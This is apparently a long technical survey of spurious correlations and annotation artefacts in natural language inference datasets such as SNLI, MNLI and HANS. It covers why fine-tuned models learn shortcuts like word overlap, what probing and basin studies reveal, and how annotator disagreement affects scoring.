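Annotators had little reason to be inventive, because nearly every caption describes somebody doing something and "the man is sleeping" contradicts almost all of them. Of the ten most frequent give-away words for contradiction that Poliak and colleagues list, three are about sleep and four about absence ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty"). Cats are common in contradictions, probably because many of the photographs show dogs. Negating the caption is also easy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of turning "A boy in a large pool" into "Nobody is in a pool", and reports that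 every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is a contradiction.

The hypotheses written for one SNLI premise, about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, show all three habits. The entailed hypothesis says there are at least three people on a loading dock. The neutral one gives her a motive, helping to provide for her family. The contradiction says she is not taking money for any of her sticks.

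Some of these habits may have come from SNLI's instructions, which used the two dogs in a field as their example. Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors", which echo the example's entailed hypothesis, are among the five words most typical of entailment. They also found that purpose clauses, like the example's "to catch a stick", are typical of neutral hypotheses. Annotators seem to have borrowed from the example's contradiction too, in which the pets are sitting on a couch. Nguyen found that 54 per cent of hypotheses with "sitting" as the main verb are contradictions and only 16 per cent are neutral.

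MNLI has fewer words tied to photographs, but similar links between words and labels. The words "never", "no" and "nothing" are disproportionately common in its contradictions, "because" and "popular" in its neutral hypotheses, and vague words such as "some" and "various" in its entailed ones. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation is not associated with contradiction in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

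Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. Half of SNLI's neutral hypotheses have nine words or more, because adding a detail makes a sentence longer, while 60 per cent of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. But no single cue covers much of the data. Each of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI appears in at most 3.2 per cent of contradictions. The 67 per cent score comes from many such cues combined.

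### Word overlap between premise and hypothesis

A hypothesis-only model can't use shortcuts that depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. The best-known of these shortcuts are the three heuristics that HANS tests. Lexical overlap is the broadest of the three. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training examples that support each one.

| Heuristic | Examples it gets right | Examples it gets wrong | Right (%) |
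|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95 |

Each row includes the examples in the rows below it. All of these counts are small compared with the training set. A model could get all 261 counterexamples wrong and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy.

The 261 counterexamples are weaker evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic than they appear. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a second shortcut, answering *contradiction* whenever only the premise is negated, and still use the overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 counterexamples, or one for every 17 examples that support the heuristic.

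SNLI is even more skewed. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8 per cent of its entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96 per cent of pairs with such hypotheses are entailments. The easiest way for annotators to write a true caption is to delete words from the one they were given, but using the same words to write a false caption, or one that might be true, takes more thought. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any dataset collected this way will have the same skew.

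Overlap varies by degree, but HANS tests only the high end. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) measured overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI and tested them on all of SNLI, with *neutral* and *contradiction* merged into non-entailment.

| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailment (%) | BERT, non-entailment (%) | RoBERTa, entailment (%) | RoBERTa, non-entailment (%) |
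|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0 but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

Both models strongly favour *entailment* only at full overlap, and a single new word in the hypothesis nearly removes this bias. At low overlap, they are biased against entailment. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias and show that it matches a correlation in the training data, where pairs with few words in common are seldom entailments. One exception is the premise "A couple sits in the grass", which entails the hypothesis "People are outside" although the two share no words. The models' low scores on such pairs are harder to interpret than the HANS results, because a model might also fail by not knowing that sitting in the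 grass means being outside.

### A statistical test for single words

Rare words make $p(l \mid w)$ unreliable. A word that occurs once always has a share of 100 per cent for some label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test that takes the number of occurrences into account. If a word carries no information about the label, its share $\hat{p}$ for any of the three labels should be close to $p_0 = 1/3$. The test measures how far it is from that, in standard errors:

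$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where $n$ is how often the word occurs. Suppose a word appears in 900 hypotheses and half of them are contradictions. The numerator is $1/2 - 1/3 = 0.167$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.222/900} = 0.0157$, so $z$ is about 10.6.

SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words, and some of them will look skewed by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which gives a threshold of about $z = 5$. The word in the example easily exceeds it. If the word had appeared in only 90 hypotheses with the same share of contradictions, its $z$ would have been 3.4, too low for the test to flag it.

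Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, smoothed to keep out rare words. For balanced labels, the unsmoothed score is $\log(\hat{p}/p_0)$, which is $\log 1.5$ for both versions of the example. Pointwise mutual information also puts very common words with a slight skew far down the list, whereas the z-test finds many of them. Its two highest-scoring words for *neutral* are "for" and "to", which fits the habit of adding a purpose, and its highest for *entailment* is "there".

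A common word can have a high $z$ even if it is a weak shortcut. A word that occurs 100,000 times with a share of 35 per cent gets a $z$ of 11.2, higher than the word in the worked example, but knowing that it is present improves a guess by less than two percentage points.

Gardner and colleagues also offer a simple model of where the skew comes from, using two labels instead of three. An annotator thinks of examples in which a word is equally likely to occur with either label, but discards those that pair the word with label 0 with probability $r$. For every example with the word and label 1 there are then $1 - r$ with the word and label 0, so

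$$p(\text{label } 1 \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With $r = 0$ the share is one half, and with $r = 0.5$ it is two thirds. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the skew in place and only makes it easier to detect. A random quarter of SNLI has far fewer words above the threshold than the full training set.

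To test whether models learn these skews, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an ALBERT encoder fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the model's average probability for that label on the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. It was higher on the high-$z$ words by 14.7 percentage points for *entailment*, 12.5 for *contradiction* and 7.9 for *neutral*. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are nothing like real examples. The model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

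### Should any single word predict the label?

The choice of $p_0 = 1/3$ depends on the strong assumption that, in a dataset that tests understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. Gardner and colleagues argue for this because meaning comes from how words combine. They call tasks of this kind competency problems, and they count every correlation between one word and a label as spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive film review. That correlation helps to classify real reviews, but a competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence and doesn't judge by that word alone.

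Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this rule fails to distinguish words that affect the label from words that only correlate with it. Take the review "the pizza was amazing", written by someone from a group that likes pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" would not change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would reverse it. Only the correlation between "pizza" and the label is likely to break for reviewers with other tastes.

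The rule can also miss words that matter. Suppose positive reviews say "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing" equally often, and negative reviews say "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious" equally often. Neither the negation nor the adjective then predicts the label on its own, but changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein shows that even a toy grammar satisfies the rule only at this exact balance, and concludes that a correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a harmful shortcut. Finding the harmful correlations therefore takes knowledge of the task.

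Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, apply a similar distinction to NLI. They ask whether changing a feature would change the label (necessity) and whether adding it would be enough to produce the label (sufficiency). In one of their examples, the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow". Nobody could label the pair without seeing the "not". Negation and word overlap are often necessary but never sufficient, so a model ought to use them together with the rest of the sentence. Two exclamation marks that an experimenter has added to neutral hypotheses are neither necessary nor sufficient, so a model ought to ignore them.

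Removing every correlation may not be a coherent goal. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a four-example training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the four pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs too would prevent this memorisation but leave the model nothing to learn from.

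The critics are more convincing about what makes a correlation spurious. The word "not" is relevant to whether two sentences contradict each other, but annotators also overused it in contradictions. Only the overuse is an artefact, and measuring it would require knowing how often negated hypotheses are contradictions in ordinary text, which may not be a third of the time. Gardner and colleagues' argument is stronger for words like "cat" and "couch", which have no general bearing on contradiction. Their test is still a good way to identify possible artefacts, and researchers have since used it to filter generated training data.

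### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models now write many training examples that crowdworkers would once have written. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's crowdworker instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b, and had each model write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They trained a hypothesis-only BERT on each version of the dataset and tested each BERT on every version.

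| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on SNLI workers (%) | Llama-2 (%) | Mistral (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

All three models left stronger artefacts than the workers did. GPT-4's were the strongest, even though Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94 per cent of its labels in a hand check, against 93 per cent for SNLI. Checking labels therefore doesn't reveal the artefacts. The classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses did better on GPT-4's than on the workers' own, which suggests that GPT-4's hypotheses contain many of the same patterns, and more consistently. GPT-4 wrote "outdoors" in entailments, "friends" and "enjoying" in neutral hypotheses, and "sleeping" in contradictions. Copying from SNLI is unlikely to explain this, since the new hypotheses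 share few words with the originals.

The models also repeated themselves far more. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in over 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, more than a fifth of them, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. In a longer follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that a simple classifier could label over 60 per cent of the model-written hypotheses correctly using only ten words. With ten words on SNLI, it barely beat always guessing the most common label. Some of the words that gave away the label came from the example in the prompt, including "catch" for Llama-2's neutral hypotheses and "couch" for Mistral's contradictions.

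Part of the difference comes from the set-up. SNLI's many workers had different habits and were told not to reuse the same sentence. A model given one premise at a time can't follow that instruction, because it has no record of what it wrote for the others. Proebsting and Poliak also used a single prompt, models from 2023 and no filtering. They did not test how much these artefacts harm a model given both the premise and the hypothesis.

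## Why do networks learn shortcuts instead of the task?

Networks learn shortcuts because a shortcut lowers the training loss quickly, and the examples that contradict it are too rare to raise the average loss much. This doesn't explain why some networks go on to learn the correct rule from the same data while others don't. To explain that difference, researchers have studied how easily a network can detect each feature, how many counterexamples it is trained on, how fine-tuning affects pre-trained knowledge, and how training runs differ by chance.

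### The gradient from a shortcut

Suppose a model can see only whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. By McCoy and colleagues' count, 2,158 of the MNLI training pairs with this feature are entailments and 261 are not. The model has to give all 2,419 pairs the same probability $p$ of entailment, so their total loss is

$$-2158\log p - 261\log(1-p)$$

Each entailment pushes the model's score for *entailment* up with a force of $1-p$, and each of the other pairs pushes it down with a force of $p$. At $p = 0.5$ the entailments win by 1,079 to about 131. The two sides balance when

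$$2158\,(1-p) = 261\,p, \qquad p = \frac{2158}{2419} \approx 0.89$$

where each comes to about 233. The model then stops changing, and it answers *entailment* for all 2,419 pairs.

Only a feature that separates the 261 from the rest, such as who did what to whom, can lower this loss further. Each of the 261 produces a gradient about eight times as large as an entailment does, but only about one in 47 random batches of 32 MNLI examples contains one of them. Labelling all 2,419 pairs perfectly would lower the average loss over the 392,702 training examples by about 0.002. Raising the model's probability for the gold label from 0.900 to 0.902 on every example would lower it by about the same amount.

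The calculation understates the value of the better feature, which would also help on pairs without full overlap. But most MNLI examples seem to need little of that help. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) mapped the training set by how readily RoBERTa-large learns each example and found that most were easy.

### Features that are easy to extract

BERT seems to have had the information it needed for HANS. Earlier researchers had recovered who does what in a sentence from BERT's representations with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT failed on every example where the subject and object were swapped. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that which of two features a network uses depends on how easily it can extract each one, as well as on the evidence in the training data.

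They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits it takes to transmit a feature's values to someone who already has the representations. To compute this, they trained a classifier on successively larger blocks of data and added up its losses on each new block. A feature that the classifier learns from a few examples has a low MDL.

Their first experiment trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, which at first appeared in every positive sequence and no negative one. They then replaced between 0 and 50 per cent of the 200,000 training sequences with counterexamples, which were negative sequences that contained a 2. When the correct rule was "contains a 1", which is as easy to detect as the shortcut, the network made no errors once 0.1 per cent of the data were counterexamples. When the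 rule was "the first number equals the last", whose MDL was about a thousand times the shortcut's, the network still made errors even with far more counterexamples.

The same pattern appeared in English. Lovering and colleagues wrote grammars for 20 datasets in which a model had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. In one, the correct rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples to the shortcut that brought the model to near-perfect performance. The easier the correct rule was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the correct rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 learned it without any counterexamples.

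Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't establish a cause. A better test would be to make a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and see whether the model then uses it more. They also didn't use any NLI datasets. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar bias in GPT-2 models trained by reinforcement learning, so the effect isn't specific to classifiers.

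Word overlap still strongly affects how newer models represent sentences. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared most of its words but meant something else. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the distractor was often closer to the original than the paraphrase was, at every depth of the network. Models trained to measure similarity of meaning did almost perfectly when the distractor changed a name, but struggled when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as which noun was the subject and which the object. HANS also tests whether models distinguish subject from object, though Rizwan and colleagues measured distances between representations, not NLI predictions.

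### How an early shortcut slows later learning

A strong feature can outweigh a more accurate one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this in a linear model with two inputs. One input always matches the label and has strength $\beta_c$. The other is a shortcut with strength $\beta_s$ that matches the label in a share $\alpha$ of examples. The shortcut dominates if

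$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

If a model's weights start at zero, the two sides are proportional to the initial gradients on the two weights. MNLI's overlap counts give $\alpha = 0.89$, so the shortcut would dominate if it were about 1.3 times as strong as the correct feature.

Learning the shortcut weakens the gradient for other features. If a second feature gives the correct label on all 2,419 overlap pairs, these pairs contribute about 1,210 to its gradient before training, when $p = 0.5$. Once the overlap feature has raised $p$ to 0.89, they contribute only 466, because the loss on the entailment pairs is already low.

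*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory for cross-entropy loss. The later paper proves that when the learning of two features is linked, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a very wide network whose output is linear in its weights.

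An experiment in the same paper used two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate them, made the network ignore the vertical one. Neither longer training nor several standard forms of regularisation changed this.

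That shortcut was never wrong on the training data, whereas MNLI's overlap rule is wrong on 261 pairs, and each pair keeps contributing a gradient of about 0.89 until the model learns something that accounts for it. Starvation should therefore slow the learning of word order without stopping it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a case where the shortcut is sometimes wrong. The label is positive if two inputs differ and negative if they match, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, usually agrees with the label. This is a crude stand-in for NLI, where the label also depends on how two things combine.

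LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a two-layer network trained by ordinary gradient descent learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Its accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the examples the shortcut gets right and 0 per cent on the others at the point where it would have learned the correct rule if there were no shortcut. But the proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. They have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule when the share is fixed, which is closer to the situation in MNLI, where 11 per cent of overlap pairs are counterexamples. The shortcut remains in a separate group of neurons. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes the same order in image classifiers, which rely mainly on colour early in training and on the shape of a digit later.

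The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has a fixed cost $L$ for stating the rule and a cost $D$ per example for the rule's errors. With $N$ examples, the correct rule becomes the cheaper one when

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{correct}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{correct}}}$$

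A better rule could save at most about 1,200 bits on MNLI's 2,419 overlap pairs, so it shortens the total description only if stating the rule takes fewer additional bits than that. A pre-trained network that already represents word order needs fewer additional bits than one with random weights. This number doesn't grow with the dataset, so more data collected in the same way can help even though the shortcut's accuracy stays the same. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits switched features in the order their theory predicts. The theory also predicts that, beyond a certain amount, more data favours learning complicated cues that hold only in the training sources.

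### Learning from a few counterexamples

Pre-trained models learn something from MNLI's counterexamples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several encoders for up to 20 passes through the training data and tested them on HANS. BERT-base without pre-training scored 49.9 per cent, no better than guessing, while the pre-trained version scored 62.5 and RoBERTa-large 77.1.

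Tu and colleagues tested whether the pre-training text alone had taught the models a rule that they could apply to HANS. They removed more and more of MNLI's neutral and contradiction examples, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. HANS accuracy fell steadily. After they had removed 6.4 per cent of the training data, or about 25,000 examples, most of the pre-trained models did no better than chance. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Pre-training had therefore made the models better at generalising from counterexamples, but they still needed some in the training data.

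The removal took away the examples from which a model could learn the correct rule, and it also made overlap a more accurate predictor of entailment. It removed far more than the full-overlap pairs, of which Tu and colleagues count 727 (McCoy and colleagues count 261, presumably because they matched words differently). Tu and colleagues' breakdown of HANS fits the loss of examples better than the change in overlap's accuracy. About 85 per cent of the 727 pairs are of the lexical-overlap type, and BERT-base scored 75.8 per cent on that part of HANS, compared with 59.1 on the constituent part and 52.7 on the subsequence part.

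The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the rule. Tu and colleagues took 11,990 training examples from HANS and the same number from PAWS, a paraphrase test in which swapping two words can change the meaning of a long question. Every model quickly reached 100 per cent on HANS but struggled to reach about 90 per cent on PAWS. This agrees with Lovering and colleagues' trade-off between evidence and ease of extraction, so the two explanations are best read as parts of a single explanation. The share of examples that carry a shortcut also affects larger language models, though less predictably. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) found that raising this share from 10 to 90 per cent often, but not always, made performance worse.

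Counterexamples also take longer to learn. In Tu and colleagues' runs, BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compared models after one epoch and after six. The table gives their medians over six runs on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, and the last column averages the two halves.

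| Model | Epochs | MNLI (%) | Overlap rule right (%) | Overlap rule wrong (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
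| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

Bandel and colleagues conclude that models adopt the overlap heuristic early in training and abandon it later. BERT-base abandoned the heuristic without learning the correct rule. It gained 40 points on examples where the heuristic is wrong but lost 35 on examples where it is right, so overall it was still close to guessing. RoBERTa-base gained 67 points and lost almost nothing. BERT-base may have needed more training, since it reached 75.8 per cent in Tu and colleagues' longer runs. MNLI accuracy rose by less than two points in every case, so anyone who stops training when it levels off will often stop before the model has learned from the counterexamples.

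### Does fine-tuning damage pre-trained features?

Another explanation is that fine-tuning itself causes the problem. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pre-trained network and trains only the classifier on top. Across ten image datasets with a distribution shift, fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing in distribution (85 per cent versus 83) but lower accuracy out of distribution (59 per cent versus 66).

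In a small example of the mechanism, the correct output is $2(x_1 + x_2)$, and pre-training supplies the feature $x_1 + x_2$, which only needs doubling. In all the training examples, $x_2$ is 0. Linear probing learns to multiply the feature by 2, which is correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning adjusts both the multiplier and the feature's coefficient on $x_1$. If both start at 1, small gradient steps bring each to about 1.41, so that their product is 2. The coefficient on $x_2$ stays at 1 because its gradient is 0 on every training example. The result is $2x_1 + 1.41x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not 0.

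Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. The damage comes from training the features while the classifier is still random, so they tried training the classifier first and then the whole network. This beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point in distribution and 10 points out of distribution. Fine-tuning did no worse when the pre-trained features were poor or the two datasets were very similar.

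The theory could explain errors on constructions that MNLI lacks, where there are no counterexamples to learn from, but it is less convincing for the overlap shortcut. Kumar and colleagues found that when the features are good and the shift is large, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing at every stage of training, so stopping early doesn't help. On HANS, however, models do better with longer training, as one would expect if they were slowly learning from rare examples.

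Both processes could still be at work, and Kumar and colleagues ran no experiments on text. A direct test would be to train a linear classifier on MNLI using a frozen encoder, then compare its HANS score with the fine-tuned encoder's. If distortion is the main problem, the linear classifier should score higher. If the problem is that overlap is easier to extract than word order, the linear classifier should rely on overlap too.

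*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that, in image models, earlier layers mostly encode the shortcut while later layers lose the correct feature. The pattern varied with the dataset and architecture, so a fixed rule about which layers to freeze is unlikely to work everywhere.

### Different solutions from the same data

None of these explanations accounts for differences between runs that share the same data and pre-trained weights. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, BERT models that did about equally well on MNLI scored between 5 and 55 per cent on the lexical-overlap examples where the heuristic fails. On examples that swap the subject and object, they scored between 0 and 66 per cent. The runs differed only in the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

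Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used these models to ask whether the good and bad runs had found different solutions or had got different distances towards the same one. They took the weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of two trained models and measured the MNLI loss of the mixtures

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

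for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. If it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them.

The five models with the best scores on HANS's lexical-overlap examples connected well to each other, and so did the five worst, but there was a barrier between the two groups. When Juneja and colleagues grouped all the models by the size of the barriers between them, they found two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster behaved as if word order did not matter. Those in the larger one did better on lexical overlap but tended to use the constituent heuristic, a shortcut that requires some grammar. A model's cluster predicted its HANS score much better than how sharply the loss rises around the model, a measure some researchers use to predict generalisation.

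Longer training doesn't necessarily move a model from one cluster to the other. On a paraphrase task, Juneja and colleagues found that models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the better cluster as training continued, while those near the centre of the worse one became more firmly part of it. This is compatible with Bandel and colleagues' results, since a median over six runs can rise even if some runs never improve. The number of counterexamples and the ease of extracting a feature therefore don't fully determine what a given run will learn. Mixtures of two poor models had a lower loss on HANS than either model alone, so even the worse basin contains better solutions than those training found.

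## What does a low out-of-distribution score show?

A low out-of-distribution score shows that a model's answers often differ from the test set's labels, but not necessarily that the model lacks the ability the test targets. The model may contain the necessary information without using it, or the people who labelled the test may have followed a different convention from those who labelled the training data. The score may also be due to chance variation between training runs, since BERT models trained on the same data can differ by 50 points on part of HANS.

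### Is the knowledge missing or unused?

Delbari and Pilehvar tested BERT's encoder separately from the classifier on top of it. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, froze the encoder, and trained a new linear classifier, called a probe, on labelled examples of the same kind as each test set. If $h$ is the encoder's output for a pair, the probe's answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k\,(W_k h + b_k)$$

where $W_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights it has learned for label $k$. If the probe scores well, flat boundaries can separate the labels, a property called linear separability. In the table, the last column is a control for which Delbari and Pilehvar shuffled the labels at random.

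| Test set | BERT's own classifier (%) | Probe (%) | Probe, shuffled labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3 | 82.4 | 48.0 |
| Length stress test | 82.3 | 80.3 | 47.7 |
| Word-overlap stress test | 59.0 | 80.9 | 48.0 |
| Negation stress test | 56.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 |
| SICK | 56.4 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| HANS, both halves | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| Numerical stress test | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |

Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder has learned what it needs and that the classifier's boundaries are in the wrong place. Fine-tuning adjusts the boundaries to fit MNLI, and nothing in the training loss penalises a bad fit elsewhere. In their plots, most HANS examples lie in the region that the classifier labels *entailment*, but the entailed and non-entailed examples form separate groups within it. HANS also became more separable as they fine-tuned BERT on more of MNLI, which suggests that the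 training contributed to the separation. However, not every dataset is separable. When they fine-tuned BERT on ordinary paraphrase data and probed it on PAWS, the probe scored 61.4 per cent, against 57.2 with shuffled labels.

The control probe got 48 per cent of examples right, but with three balanced labels in random order it should get only about 33 per cent of new examples right. Delbari and Pilehvar attribute the higher score to the many dimensions and the small datasets. Those only help a probe on examples it has already seen, so at least the control seems to have been scored on its own training examples. This probably changes little, because the real probes beat the control by a wide margin.

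A bigger problem is that the probe could predict the labels in HANS by recognising templates, without comparing the two sentences, because every pair from a given template has the same label. Shuffling the labels of individual examples doesn't test for this, because it destroys the link between template and label. A better control would give each template a random label, and a better test would train the probe on some templates and score it on the rest. The numerical test has a similar weakness. A program wrote its hypotheses by changing a number or adding "more than" or "less than", so the probe may be able to predict the label from the type of edit. This could explain why the probe does best on the two sets where the classifier appears to do worst.

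The negation and word-overlap results are better evidence for Delbari and Pilehvar's view. Naik and colleagues added the same phrase to every hypothesis, whatever its label, so the phrase can't help a probe predict the label. The probe still scored about 80 per cent, nearly as high as on unchanged MNLI. Evidently, BERT's representations kept most of their information about each pair, and the added phrase moved them across the classifier's boundaries.

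Even so, a model may answer without using information that a probe can find in it, as seems to have happened with BERT's knowledge of who does what to whom. Someone who checks summaries with an NLI model sees only the label, and finding better decision boundaries takes labelled examples of the new kind, as Delbari and Pilehvar acknowledge. Whether the encoder already has the information matters more when choosing a remedy, because if it does, retraining only the classifier might be enough.

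### What happens when overlap no longer predicts the label

Delbari and Pilehvar also tested whether the overlap shortcut causes the low HANS scores. They sorted MNLI's training examples into 100 bins by the percentage of overlap between premise and hypothesis, and kept equal numbers of the three labels in each bin, so that overlap carried no information about the label. The table gives averages over five runs of BERT-base.

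| Training data | Examples | MNLI (%) | HANS entailment (%) | HANS non-entailment (%) | HANS overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 392,000 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 32.4 | 65.0 |
| Balanced by overlap | 235,000 | 81.6 | 79.1 | 48.8 | 63.9 |

They argue that balancing should have raised the overall score if overlap were the main cause of the bias. But the results on the two halves of HANS suggest that balancing reduced the model's tendency to answer *entailment* without helping it tell the two kinds of pair apart. The model trained on all of MNLI answered *entailment* for 97.7 per cent of the entailed pairs and 67.6 per cent of the others, or about 83 per cent of HANS altogether, when the correct share is 50. After balancing, the rates were 79.1 and 51.2 per cent, or about 65 per cent altogether, so balancing removed roughly half of the excess. The gap between the two rates, which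 measures how well the model distinguishes the pairs, went from 30 points to 28.

So the shortcut seems to cause much of the bias towards *entailment*, but removing it doesn't teach the model word order. This is unsurprising, because balancing only deletes examples. McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 non-entailed pairs with full overlap in MNLI, and keeping equal numbers of *neutral* and *contradiction* examples may discard some of those. The balanced set is also 40 per cent smaller. Without a run on 235,000 randomly chosen examples, it is hard to know how much of the loss on MNLI and on HANS's entailment half comes from the smaller size.

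### When people disagree about the label

People disagree about many NLI examples, so scoring against a single gold label can count a defensible answer as an error. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked whether this disagreement is just carelessness. They took about 100 pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from definitely not true to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

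For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which is what careless errors around one true answer would produce, and the other could have several peaks. For most pairs, the extra peaks made no difference. When they did, they usually improved the predictions of those ten ratings, so the raters of those pairs held different views that other raters shared.

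For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 judgments per example, using the usual three labels. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 development examples from SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on aligning language models when labels are ambiguous, uses examples from ChaosNLI.

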